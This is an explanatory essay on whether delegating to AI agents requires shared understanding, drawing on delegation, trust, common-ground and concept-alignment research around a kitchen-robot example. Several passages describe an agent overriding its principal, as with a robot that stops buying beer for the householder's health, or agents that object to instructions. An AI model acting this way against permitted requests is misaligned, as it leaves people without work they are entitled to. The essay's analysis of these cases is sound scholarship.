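# Whether Delegating Tasks to AI Agents Requires a Shared Understanding of the Physical, Social and Moral World

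## What delegation, reliance and common ground mean

In delegation, one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the delegate. The delegate used to be a person or an organisation, but increasingly it is an AI agent, an AI system that chooses and takes actions to pursue a goal rather than only answering questions. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether delegating to an AI agent requires the principal and the agent to share an understanding of the physical world, of how people live together and of what is right.

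Delegating tasks to AI agents was common by late 2026. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an October study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, describes agents such as Claude Cowork as taking on a broad and open-ended range of tasks. People give these agents vague instructions in ordinary language, which leaves the agents more discretion over how to do the work. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write that the most commercially mature agents work entirely inside software. Companies already use them for programming, research and office workflows. Robots mostly remain in research and early deployment, although AI systems already pilot vehicles.

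### The kitchen robot

Chai and Railton imagine a humanoid robot with the "seemingly mundane task of keeping your food-supply replenished". The robot has to watch what the householder eats and when, inspect the fridge, freezer and cupboards, work out what is missing, find a seller, place an order and put the goods away. It also has to move whatever blocks its view, read the "Best Before" dates, set expired food aside and put the rest back in order, without knocking anyone over. The householder has spelled out almost none of these steps. Chai and Railton think the task takes more complex reasoning and planning than answering typed questions does.

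Suppose the householder has a flatmate. Some of what the instruction leaves out is physical, such as that milk spoils within days and rice does not, or that a full jar may stand behind the empty one. Some of it is social. The good cheese belongs to the flatmate, who may not want anyone to replace it or eat it. Some of it is moral. The flatmate keeps medicine in the fridge, and a robot that clears out old and unused items could easily throw it away, because nobody ever eats it and the date on the box may have passed. Most people would leave it alone without stopping to think, drawing on all three kinds of understanding: the medicine has to stay cold, it belongs to someone else, and losing it could do serious harm.

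### Closed and open delegation

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi (1999) set out a vocabulary for instructions of this kind. In their account, A (the principal) delegates to B (the delegate) when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. They write the task as a pair (α, g), where α is the action and g is the state of the world it should bring about. In closed delegation, the principal specifies the task completely, for example "buy two litres of this milk from this shop and put them on the top shelf". In open delegation, the principal may specify only g, such as "keep the kitchen stocked", and leave the delegate to find α. Most real instructions fall somewhere between. A principal can also leave the timing open, as in "restock when necessary", so that the delegate has to judge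 when restocking is necessary.

People delegate openly to save effort, or because they lack the skill to plan the task themselves. Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on ignorance, because often only the delegate, on the spot, has the up-to-date knowledge the plan needs. The householder at work, for example, does not know what the flatmate finished at breakfast, and a longer instruction written the night before would not have helped. More detailed instructions make a task less open, but Falcone and Castelfranchi add that some openness always remains, since an autonomous agent must at least monitor and adjust what it is doing.

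In open delegation, the principal also hands over the search for a plan and the choice among plans. The principal can still check the result, assign the checking to the delegate or a third party, or leave the result unchecked. A very open task can therefore have very strict checks, which is important to those who think checks are enough.

Discretion has a cost, even when the delegate means only to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several ways in which a delegate can depart from the letter of a request:

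- In *overhelp* the delegate does more than the principal asked. The robot buys the milk and also stocks up for weekend guests.
- In *critical help* it reaches the result by another route. The usual butter has sold out, so the robot buys a different brand.
- In *hyper-critical help* it serves an interest that the principal had not considered, at the expense of the request. The robot stops buying beer for the sake of the householder's health.

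They argue that the better a delegate is at solving problems, the less passively obedient it is and the more likely the principal is to get something unexpected. Telling welcome surprises from unwelcome ones requires knowing the principal's wider goals.

### Reliance and trust

The householder who leaves for work expects the robot to perform. Whether that expectation amounts to trust depends on the distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier made influential. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) holds that to trust someone is to rely on that person's good will, and that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, for example, customers may have to go on buying there, and they may rely on the owner's concern for profit or on the poisoner's fear of a new security guard. Similarly, Kant's neighbours used his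 regular habits as a clock, so he might have disappointed them by sleeping in one morning, but he would not have betrayed them.

In Baier's account of trust, which closely resembles open delegation, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because she took charge of more than the parents entrusted to her. Even an errand that looks completely specified needs judgment. If a child sent to post a letter finds the mailbox sealed, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge or wander far off in search of another box. Baier also saw that a delegate can abuse discretion and pass off the harm as an honest mistake.

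Philosophers still argue about what trust adds to reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry sets out the main objections to Baier's answer, good will. People seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore hold that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests. If they are right, asking whether a robot deserves trust partly means asking whether it shares the householder's values. Past some threshold, the more closely one person watches and constrains another, the less the watcher trusts the other, so a householder who reads the robot's log every evening may be relying on it without trusting it.

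It is also unclear whether a machine is the kind of thing people can trust. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, restricts trust to things that have wills. She counts firms and government bodies as having wills, but not machinery, on which people can only rely. Her "artificial" agents are institutions of that kind, and the passage does not settle which group an AI agent belongs to. "Reliance" is the safer word for what the householder does, since it implies nothing about the robot's motives. "Trust" fits only if the householder also expects the robot to respond to his or her interests, so that a failure could be a betrayal.

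### Common ground

Psychologists and linguists developed the idea of common ground to explain conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, begin with two people playing a Mozart duet. The players must coordinate on content, by playing the same piece, and on process, by matching entrances, loudness and tempo. To do this, they need common ground, which Clark and Brennan define as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions", and they need to update it from moment to moment.

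The word "mutual" carries much of the definition. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. It is not enough that each of them expects the meeting. Each must also take it that the other expects it, and that both of them see the matter this way. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives the idea a formal statement. Write A(φ) for "everyone accepts φ for the purposes of the conversation" and B(φ) for "everyone believes φ". For Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, φ is common ground when all of the following hold:

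A(φ), B(A(φ)), B(B(A(φ))), and so on without end.

Nobody mentally works through an infinite list, and even four levels of it come to 30 separate propositions for two people. The philosopher David Lewis offered a more plausible account, in which common ground rests on a shared basis, such as a spoken agreement, that shows both parties the same thing and that they have both seen it. A label stuck on the flatmate's medicine while the robot watches might provide such a basis in the kitchen.

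The requirement is weaker than the infinite list makes it seem. People can accept something for a purpose without believing it. In one of Stalnaker's cases, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini". Bob knows the glass holds Perrier, but he lets it pass because he can tell whom she means. Clark and Brennan likewise grant that understanding is never perfect. People aim for a level "sufficient for current purposes", and that level may be fairly low for stocking a fridge.

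Common ground can also fail without anyone noticing. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things. Suppose the householder asks for "the usual milk", meaning the milk he or she drinks, but the robot's record of what is usual combines what both residents drink. Neither has a reason to question the request, so the householder discovers the mismatch only when the wrong carton arrives. Sometimes the listener notices a problem but cannot resolve it. If Alice says "she" with a vague gesture towards several women, Bob knows that she has a particular woman in mind but not which one.

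The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry distinguishes communal common ground, which people have as members of a culture or profession, from personal common ground, which comes from experiences they have shared. A newly delivered robot might have a working substitute for communal common ground, such as knowing that milk goes in the fridge, but no personal common ground, such as knowing that the lower shelf is the flatmate's. The entry is sceptical even about communal common ground with chatbots. It argues that people can establish only limited common ground with them because they have no human-like biography and belong to no cultural community beyond that of English speakers.

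According to the same entry, joint activities are impossible without the right common ground, and the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues base their theory of joint activity on a similar idea. Joint activity is work in which each party's actions depend on the other's, as in a duet. It is much less obvious that a householder who gives one instruction and leaves for the day is taking part in a joint activity.

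### What "shared understanding" and "precondition" can mean

Shared understanding is broader than common ground. It covers the concepts, beliefs and values about the physical, social and moral world that the principal and delegate have in common, and each side's awareness of which of these the other holds. They can have some of these four parts without the others, and the work in the kitchen goes wrong in a different way depending on which one is missing.

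| Missing part | What happens in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Same concepts | The householder sorts food into "fine" and "off". The robot sorts it into "in date" and "out of date", and bins a sound piece of hard cheese. |
| Same beliefs | Both mean the same thing by "off", but the robot's estimate of how long eggs keep is too short. |
| Same values | Both predict that the yoghurt will be off tomorrow. The householder hates waste and would eat it today; the robot throws it out to make room. |
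| Each side knowing what the other has | The robot would never touch the medicine, but the householder has no way of knowing this and checks the fridge every night. |

In the last row, the food is fine but the householder loses time, and saving time was much of the reason to delegate. The rows also show why shared values alone would not protect the cheese or the eggs.

"Precondition" is just as ambiguous. Someone who calls shared understanding a precondition of delegation may mean that without it the act is not delegation at all. Longin and Nguyen's *Delegation as a communicative act* gives an analysis of this type. A car owner who delegates a repair to a mechanic must intend the mechanic to do it, think it possible, and mean to communicate both that he is relying on the mechanic and that the mechanic now has permission. The owner must also have the authority to give that permission, which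 the mechanic lacked before. These conditions do not include shared values, or any shared concepts beyond those needed to communicate the message. But the authority condition does mean that the householder in the kitchen example cannot delegate the disposal of the flatmate's medicine, because the householder has no authority to permit it.

Other definitions are looser or stricter. Falcone and Castelfranchi recognise a "weak" delegation in which A counts on something that B will do anyway, with no request or agreement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability, "clarity of intent" and mechanisms for establishing trust. An argument that delegation by its nature requires shared understanding therefore depends heavily on the definition it starts from, and is little help to a householder deciding whether to buy the robot.

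A second claim is that delegation without shared understanding will fail. This is a claim about outcomes, and a single clear success refutes its strict form. The more defensible version is that such delegation usually fails on certain kinds of tasks, and only a record of results can show whether that is true.

A third claim is that delegating without a shared understanding is imprudent. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that open delegation presupposes a model of the delegate's competence, meaning that the principal must have grounds to think the delegate can find a plan, choose well among alternatives, persist and control its own performance. A householder without such grounds is gambling, even if the robot stocks the kitchen perfectly. But prudence here requires knowledge about the robot, which the householder might get from a long trial period without sharing much understanding with it.

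Finally, the claim may be that such delegation is morally wrong. Delegation that is likely to go well can still wrong somebody. The flatmate, for example, never agreed to let a machine make decisions about the medicine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises a similar worry about fully autonomous agents, which people would have to trust with moral decisions. It expresses doubt that people will ever choose to permit this, since present agents are "severely lacking" in the capacity to make such decisions.

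The debate has three positions. The common-ground view is that open delegation is safe or sensible only if the agent shares people's understanding of the world. This is why Chai and Railton want agents to become "genuine collaborators" and why Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, want "partners in thought". The reliability view is that a good record and adequate checks are enough, whatever concepts or values the agent may have. The tool view is that AI is an instrument to which the idea of common ground does not apply. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, similarly warns against attaching human moral activities such as trust to AI.

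## The case that delegation requires common ground

The common-ground view draws on older research into human teams. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) described what people need to work together and asked how far machines could provide it. They extended the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation to relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of school football teams.

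### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues say joint activity requires an intention to work together and actions that depend on one another. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and combine the halves at the end are only working in parallel.

People engaged in joint activity must be able to predict one another's actions, including how long those actions will take and how difficult they will be. They need enough common ground to interpret one another's messages, and they must be able to redirect one another when conditions change. All of this depends on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to work together and accept the effort that coordination takes. Under the compact, people set aside some of their short-term aims, watch for and repair misunderstandings, and tell the others before they drop out.

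They illustrate this with a convoy of two cars, an example adapted from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob does not know the way home from a party, but Alice does, and she is going to a place near his home. Bob could follow her car without asking, which Falcone and Castelfranchi would call "weak" delegation. But if Alice does not know he is there, she might speed through traffic or take a complicated short cut. Bob might see her turning down side streets, decide she is lost and give up. If they agree to drive in convoy, Alice slows down and keeps to the simpler route, and neither leaves without telling the other.

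### Short messages and the cost of long ones

The chapter opens with two anaesthetists looking after a patient during surgery on a cerebral aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel in the brain. While the senior anaesthetist is out checking on another case, the patient's heart rate drops. The junior treats it and pages the senior, but the treatment overshoots and the heart starts to race. The senior comes back, looks at the monitors and says, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart is beating fast. The junior replies, "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic", meaning too slow.

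From the reply, which would sound like banter to an outsider, the senior anaesthetist learns that the heart had been too slow earlier and that too fast is the safer error in this operation. The two can then look for what caused the earlier drop in heart rate. Klein and colleagues trace common ground to what people bring with them, what has happened so far and what they can see now. The senior anaesthetist had the training and could see the monitors but had missed that drop, so a few words were enough to explain the situation.

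Klein and colleagues argue that without common ground, people would have to spell out every vague or ambiguous reference, which would take a great deal of time and effort. In a relay race, for example, the incoming runner shouts "stick", and the runner ahead reaches back for the baton. Klein and colleagues' full version of that message takes 32 words, which a sprinter has neither the breath nor the time to say.

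People who delegate to AI agents already spell out some of what they would leave unsaid to a colleague. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two specifications for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. For the colleague, they mostly described the goal and let the person decide how to reach it. For the AI system, they wrote rigid, step-by-step instructions. One participant gave the AI system everything in the colleague's version, then added a list of five things to report every day and an instruction never to make assumptions. Participants felt they could be brief with a colleague because hiring had already established what the person knew. But they did not run the specifications, so the study measures what people think AI systems lack, which may differ from what the systems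 do lack.

Longer instructions help only if the writer knows what to put in them. In another of Klein and colleagues' examples, Gary asks his associate Veronica to send "the presentation" to Dave, who is to give Gary's talk in Vienna. Veronica sends the slides. Gary also meant a separate file of exercises, but Dave does not ask for it because he has never heard of the exercises. Gary assumes from the lack of questions that Dave has everything, and he discovers the mistake only because he drops in on Dave the day before the trip. Klein and colleagues doubt that asking Veronica to report back would have helped, since the request seemed clear to her. They think Gary should have explained its purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session that Gary had run in Scotland.

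They find the same kind of breakdown between people and machines. A pilot enters altitude limits for an approach to one runway, and air traffic control then switches the flight to the parallel runway. A human co-pilot would know that the limits still applied. The flight software deletes them when the pilot enters the new runway, and the only sign is that two indicators disappear from the display. In a simulator study of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. This is strong evidence that people need to be able to predict the machines they work with, but weaker evidence that the machines need to share their understanding, because a designer could solve the problem by making the software keep the limits until the pilot cancels them.

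### Partners in thought

Collins and colleagues apply similar ideas to thinking together, for example when people plan, learn or write with a machine. Their diagrams of a tool and a "thought partner" differ in one element: the partner also has beliefs about the person using it. They set three conditions for a good thought partner:

- It understands the person's goals, plans and limitations, and also the person's beliefs, including false ones.
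- The person can understand it, because it acts and communicates in ways that people find easy to follow.
- Both have an accurate understanding of the world and work from a shared representation of it, or at least of the task.

One of their examples is CLIPS, a system that infers what a person wants from that person's words and actions. A cook says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" and CLIPS infers that they are making pizza together. It treats the cook as someone who chooses words to further a joint plan, and it uses a language model to estimate how likely those words would be under each possible goal. Leaving the cook's actions aside, the inference follows Bayes' rule, where g is a goal and u is what the cook said:

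P(g | u) ∝ P(u | g) × P(g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the cook speaks there is a 30% chance the goal is pizza, a 50% chance it is salad and a 20% chance it is plain bread. Suppose also that the cook would say those words 20% of the time when making pizza, 1% when making salad and 2% when making bread. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06, 0.005 and 0.004, and dividing pizza's 0.06 by their total raises its probability to about 87%. Pizza overtakes salad, which was the most likely goal at first, because people making salad seldom mention dough.

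To make this inference, the system needs an accurate model of what cooks want and how they talk, but it does not need to share the cook's tastes or values. Collins and colleagues warn that others could use accurate models of people to mislead, manipulate or spy on them. They also distinguish a machine designed around people from one that resembles them, and recommend keeping a clear line between humans and machines.

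A later paper by Collins, Wong and colleagues, *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, is about collaborations that last for months or years. Partners may begin with different knowledge, and even different goals, and close the gaps by talking. Over time, they develop a specialised vocabulary, like the anaesthetists' shorthand. In this picture, partners build much of their common ground by working together, so not all of it can be required before they start.

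A machine can also be too similar to its user. It may then be easy to predict but add nothing, like a maths assistant that lists theorems the student already knows. A machine built only to make up for the student's weaknesses may produce a proof the student cannot follow. Collins and colleagues want something in between, such as an assistant that suggests a new lemma to go with the student's own sketch of the proof. They are unsure whether even that assistant should be called a "partner". Partnership may depend on each side regarding the other as a person who chooses to continue, and if so, shared knowledge alone would never be enough.

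### Collaborators who can object

Chai and Railton want AI agents to be collaborators "with some critical perspective" rather than extensions of the people who use them. They describe several levels of alignment, the matching of an AI system's behaviour to human values and purposes. Agents need to be sensitive to widely held ethical principles and to how people and cultures differ. When an agent and a person work on a task together, they also need "mutual alignment", which Chai and Railton describe as a common-ground understanding of the situation and its purposes.

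The critical perspective matters because the principal may be mistaken or malicious. If the householder in the kitchen example told the robot to throw out the flatmate's medicine, an obedient robot would do it. Chai and Railton argue that making agents wholly subject to their users would not make the world safer, since some users have dangerous aims. Some decisions also come too fast for a person to review, as when a driverless car has to avoid a collision. Chai and Railton doubt that fixed rules could cover such cases, because the effects of an action depend on its context. They compare the judgment agents need to the judgment children acquire as they grow up.

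To object to an instruction, an agent must be able to see what is wrong with it, and the principal must be able to understand the objection. This is perhaps the most demanding form of common ground in the debate. An agent that can object may also do so mistakenly, and a robot that refuses to buy beer because it has misjudged the householder's health is worse than one that just buys it.

### The argument in four steps

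None of these authors states the whole argument about open delegation, but their work suggests the following version:

1. In open delegation, the principal and the agent take part in a joint activity.
2. Joint activity succeeds only if the parties have common ground.
3. For everyday tasks, this common ground includes an understanding of the physical, social and moral world.
4. Open delegation of everyday tasks to an AI agent therefore succeeds only if the agent shares that understanding.

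Klein and colleagues' own definition casts doubt on premise 1. They quote their co-author David Woods: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." By that standard, a householder who leaves for work while the robot does all the restocking is not cooperating with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats assigning authority and weighing the risks as part of delegating, but a principal could do both before the work starts and then take no further part in it.

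A defender could reply that relay runners also run mostly alone. Klein and colleagues treat joint activity as a series of phases, and the phase that relay teammates have to coordinate is the handover of the baton. A delegated task has at least two handovers, when the principal gives the instruction and when the principal takes back the result, and long tasks may have more. Klein and colleagues expected that agents would one day work for long periods with only occasional supervision, and that people would then have to catch up quickly on hours or days of events they had not followed.

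Recent evidence suggests that many long tasks involve this kind of exchange. *Kolab* (2026) is a collection of more than 115 hours of screen recordings in which 50 professionals from 40 occupations work with AI agents. It reports that people care more about continuing interaction, such as the chance to revise a plan, than about whether an agent can finish in one attempt. But the participants were there to collaborate with agents, so the recordings provide little evidence about tasks that people would rather hand over without further involvement. Premise 1 is true of some delegated work, and of the beginning and end of nearly all of it, but not of the long middle stretch when the agent works alone.

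However, the argument does not need premise 1, because an open instruction relies on background knowledge even if the parties never interact again. Klein and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks an online service for directions. The services of 2004 could find the fastest or shortest route, but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the traveller already knows of the area and which landmarks they would recognise. The traveller and the service may have no further contact, but the answer is still good only if it suits the traveller. I would therefore base the case on what open instructions require rather than on joint activity.

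Premise 2 is too strong. Klein and colleagues say that missing common ground causes difficulties, but these may be minor for a small task. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who build or use systems based on language models. They conclude that a single request and response can work with very little shared understanding when the task is bounded and low-risk, such as summarising a text. On longer tasks, people often go back and forth with the system in what looks like a partnership, but the people do nearly all the work of finding and fixing misunderstandings. Collaboration becomes more stable when the system states its assumptions and helps reveal mistakes.

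Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure performance, and their 16 interviews cannot show how common each pattern is. Their proposal to ask who has to do the repair work is still useful, because delegation without common ground can appear to succeed. The finished work may be good only because the principal spent the afternoon correcting it. They also found that teams narrow tasks and use fixed formats so that people and the system have less to keep track of together. This avoids the problem by making the delegation less open-ended, but it also loses some of the benefit.

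Some requirements of joint activity do not depend on the agent's understanding. Klein and colleagues describe "policies", rules that limit what an agent can do and that people can change while it is running. A separate mechanism enforces these policies, so they bind a faulty or malicious agent as firmly as a good one. Similarly, a lock on the flatmate's shelf would protect the medicine regardless of what the robot believed about it.

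### How much the parties have to share

Premise 3 depends on what common ground contains. The kinds of shared knowledge that Klein and colleagues consider most important are fairly specific to the work: each person's role, skills and goals, the routines the team can carry out, and pressures such as tiredness or lack of time. They don't include a general moral outlook among them. Drivers on a motorway coordinate with strangers whose goals and opinions they don't know by relying on traffic rules, brake lights and indicators.

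Klein and colleagues also describe common ground as a process in which people keep testing, updating and repairing their understanding of one another, rather than as having the same knowledge and goals. Common ground constantly erodes because people see different things and interpret them differently, and documentation cannot prevent this. Differences in background can improve a team's work by forcing its members to reconcile their views. On this account, an agent that notices misunderstandings and asks good questions may be a better delegate than one that starts with more of the principal's beliefs but never checks them.

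But someone has to notice a misunderstanding before anyone can repair it. Nobody repaired the one about the Vienna presentation until Gary happened to drop in, because nobody had seen anything wrong. Likewise, a robot that regards the flatmate's medicine as another old item in the fridge has no reason to ask about it. The most defensible form of premise 3 is that an agent must share enough of the principal's understanding to recognise when it should ask. This requires much less than a complete human outlook, though it may still require some grasp of ownership and harm. Whether it also requires concept alignment, a match between the concepts that the two parties use, is a separate question.

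Klein and colleagues did not require complete common ground either. They thought that no machine that existed or was in prospect in 2004 could enter fully into the Basic Compact, and that future agents might at best take part as a young child does. Yet they still gave advice on designing such agents, and wrote that automation must meet their requirements "to some degree". Stefik (2024) points out in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* that they were showing how hard it would be to build human-like collaborators, not advocating them.

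Chai and Railton concede that human minds are opaque, as neural networks are, and that people still manage to live together reasonably safely. People infer what others believe and want from behaviour that would fit many different explanations. Researchers can even examine the inside of a network in ways that they cannot examine a person. But people have similar bodies and grow up in similar ways, which helps them guess correctly about one another. AI agents lack that shared background, so Chai and Railton think the risk of misunderstanding is much greater between people and AI agents than among people. Delegation therefore does not require full transparency, but the lack of it matters more when the delegate is a machine.

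### Compatible representations

A weaker version of the common-ground view comes from work on meaningful human control, an idea that arose in debates about autonomous weapons. It holds that people should remain in control of AI systems and morally responsible for what those systems do. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on two conditions proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, much as mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

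To help engineers meet these conditions, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that people and AI agents should have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the task, the setting, their roles and each other's abilities. They call compatible representations "shared", even if they are not identical. For example, the vehicle needs to account for a driver's slow reactions, and the driver needs to know which situations the vehicle handles badly.

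They illustrate incompatibility with a car whose driver believes the automation is in control while the automation treats the driver as in control. Both might represent the road accurately, but neither would be controlling the car. A small mismatch about roles can be more dangerous than a large difference in how the two represent everything else.

How much an agent needs to represent depends on the task. A self-driving car approaching a pedestrian may need to represent only the person's position and path, or it may also need to estimate their age and intentions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave designers to work this out for each context. The requirement is stricter in hiring, where an AI system that scores applicants for teamwork or creativity has to use those words in the same sense as the employer and the applicants. Because the meanings vary from job to job, compatibility here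 comes close to having the same concept.

The kitchen robot shows both the appeal of compatibility and its main difficulty. The householder leaves the medicine alone because the flatmate needs it, and the robot does so because it never moves anything from the flatmate's shelf. On an ordinary day, these different representations lead to the same action. But if the fridge breaks down, the householder would move the medicine somewhere cold, while the robot would leave it to spoil. A principal who settles for compatibility therefore needs some idea of the situations the agent will face.

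## The argument that shared concepts come before shared values

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask only that a person's and an agent's representations be compatible. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) ask for more in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They argue that what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they are using at the time. If so, an AI system must align its concepts with a person's before it can learn that person's values. For example, an observer who assumes that someone standing in a bike lane has noticed the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

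The same difficulty arises between people. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, describe a young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. If the liquid is juice, the child and an adult may both want to share it fairly and still disagree about what a fair share is, because the child has no concept of volume.

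### Inferring goals from behaviour

The 2023 paper makes the argument precise for inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine watches someone act and works out which goals would make those actions sensible. Researchers write the goals as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number. The method is attractive because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. For example, Rawat and Rust note in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that it is unclear what reward would train a robot to clean a table.

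Inferred goals also carry over to new settings. A machine that has learned from meals at home that someone dislikes spinach can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved route quality by 16–24%.

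Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the machine needs further assumptions, usually that people know how their surroundings work and, apart from some random error, choose the best means to their goals. Rane and colleagues reject these assumptions. People have limited attention, so they plan with a construal, a simplified picture of the situation. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the example of a driver overtaking on a highway. The driver has to think about the car ahead and a car in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside, because leaving it out makes the plan simpler and no worse.

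Other construals leave out something important, such as what a person doesn't know. Suppose the householder in the kitchen example never eats the good jam because the cereal hides the jar. A robot that assumes the householder knows about the jar would conclude that they dislike the jam, and stop buying it.

### Alice and the bakery

In the main example from Rane and colleagues, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, where she would have to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice does not know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

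The standard method applies Bayes' rule, as CLIPS did to the cook's words, and infers only the reward function R from the path ζ that the person takes. Rane and colleagues add T̃, the person's construal of how the environment works, and infer both together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with no opinion about which place Alice prefers or whether she knows about the unlocked building, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. Suppose also that Alice acts on her preferences and beliefs 98% of the time, and that the observer sees her take three walks. On two of them, the bakery is inside the courtyard, and Alice goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third, the bakery is on an open street, and she goes to the bakery.

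An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building would put the chance that she prefers the bakery at 2%. An observer who also allows that she may not know about it would put the chance at 96%, because all three walks are likely only if she prefers the bakery and does not know about the building.

Alice's problem may not be one of concepts. She knows what an unlocked building is but has a false belief about this one. Rane and colleagues' idea of a construal covers ignorance, inattention and the lack of a concept, although these call for different remedies. A sign on the door would be enough to correct Alice's belief, but the child would need to learn about volume.

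### How large the error can be

To show that ignoring construals is risky, Rane and colleagues borrow a result from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. Viano and colleagues studied machines that learn from an expert whose environment works differently from their own, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on another type of car. Rane and colleagues treat the person's construal as the expert's environment. They compare two machines, one that allows for the construal and one that does not. If V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards that the two can expect in the real environment, then

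|V₁ − V₂| ≤ d × γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later, and Rmax is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The mismatch, d, measures how far the construal is from reality. Each action in each place has a sum of the differences between the real and expected probabilities of every result, and d is the largest of these sums.

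For a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 = 18. Total reward can range from −10 to 10, so the total rewards from two ways of acting can differ by at most 20. The bound is therefore close to the largest possible error, but the actual error may be much smaller.

The bound is even less informative in Alice's case. She expects a door to stay shut when it would certainly open, so the mismatch is 2, the maximum. The bound is then 180, although the gap cannot exceed 20. Both papers call the bound tight, but the example Viano and colleagues construct to show this has a gap of only d × γ / (1 − γ). With the first set of numbers, that gap is 1.8, a tenth of the bound.

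### What the experiments found

Rane and colleagues then tested the idea in simulations. Walkers crossed three grids, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that stood for buildings. The blocks had notches that walkers could pass through, like Alice's unlocked building, but some walkers treated every block as solid. When the walkers understood the notches, the joint method and the standard method did equally well. The methods differed when a walker preferred the pink goal but did not understand the notches, and so could reach it in only one of the three grids. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the standard method inferred, with high confidence, a preference for yellow.

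Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people. They asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable, and whether the walker preferred the pink goal. Most participants got the preferences right:

| Walker | Participants who inferred the right preference |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
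| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

Guessing would have given 50%. People's judgments had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each figure is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that walkers would always choose their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that people can reason about construals when someone points out the possibility, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

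*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* provides further evidence that people consider more than the act itself when they interpret behavior. In this 2026 study, 481 people in one experiment and 237 in another interpreted scenes in which two people shared food. When two people in a formal relationship bit from the same burrito, observers were more likely to infer that a less intimate way of sharing would have taken effort, for example because the utensils were far away. A standard model's answers were almost the same whatever the relationship.

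Construals are harder for machines to recover without a short list to choose from. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different attentional biases and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 drives. They could estimate a bias towards ignoring traffic cones fairly well, but a bias towards ignoring parked cars was harder to detect. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that drivers tended to attend to parked cars despite the bias, which left little trace in their behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to real traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, but the drivers in those scenes were again simulated.

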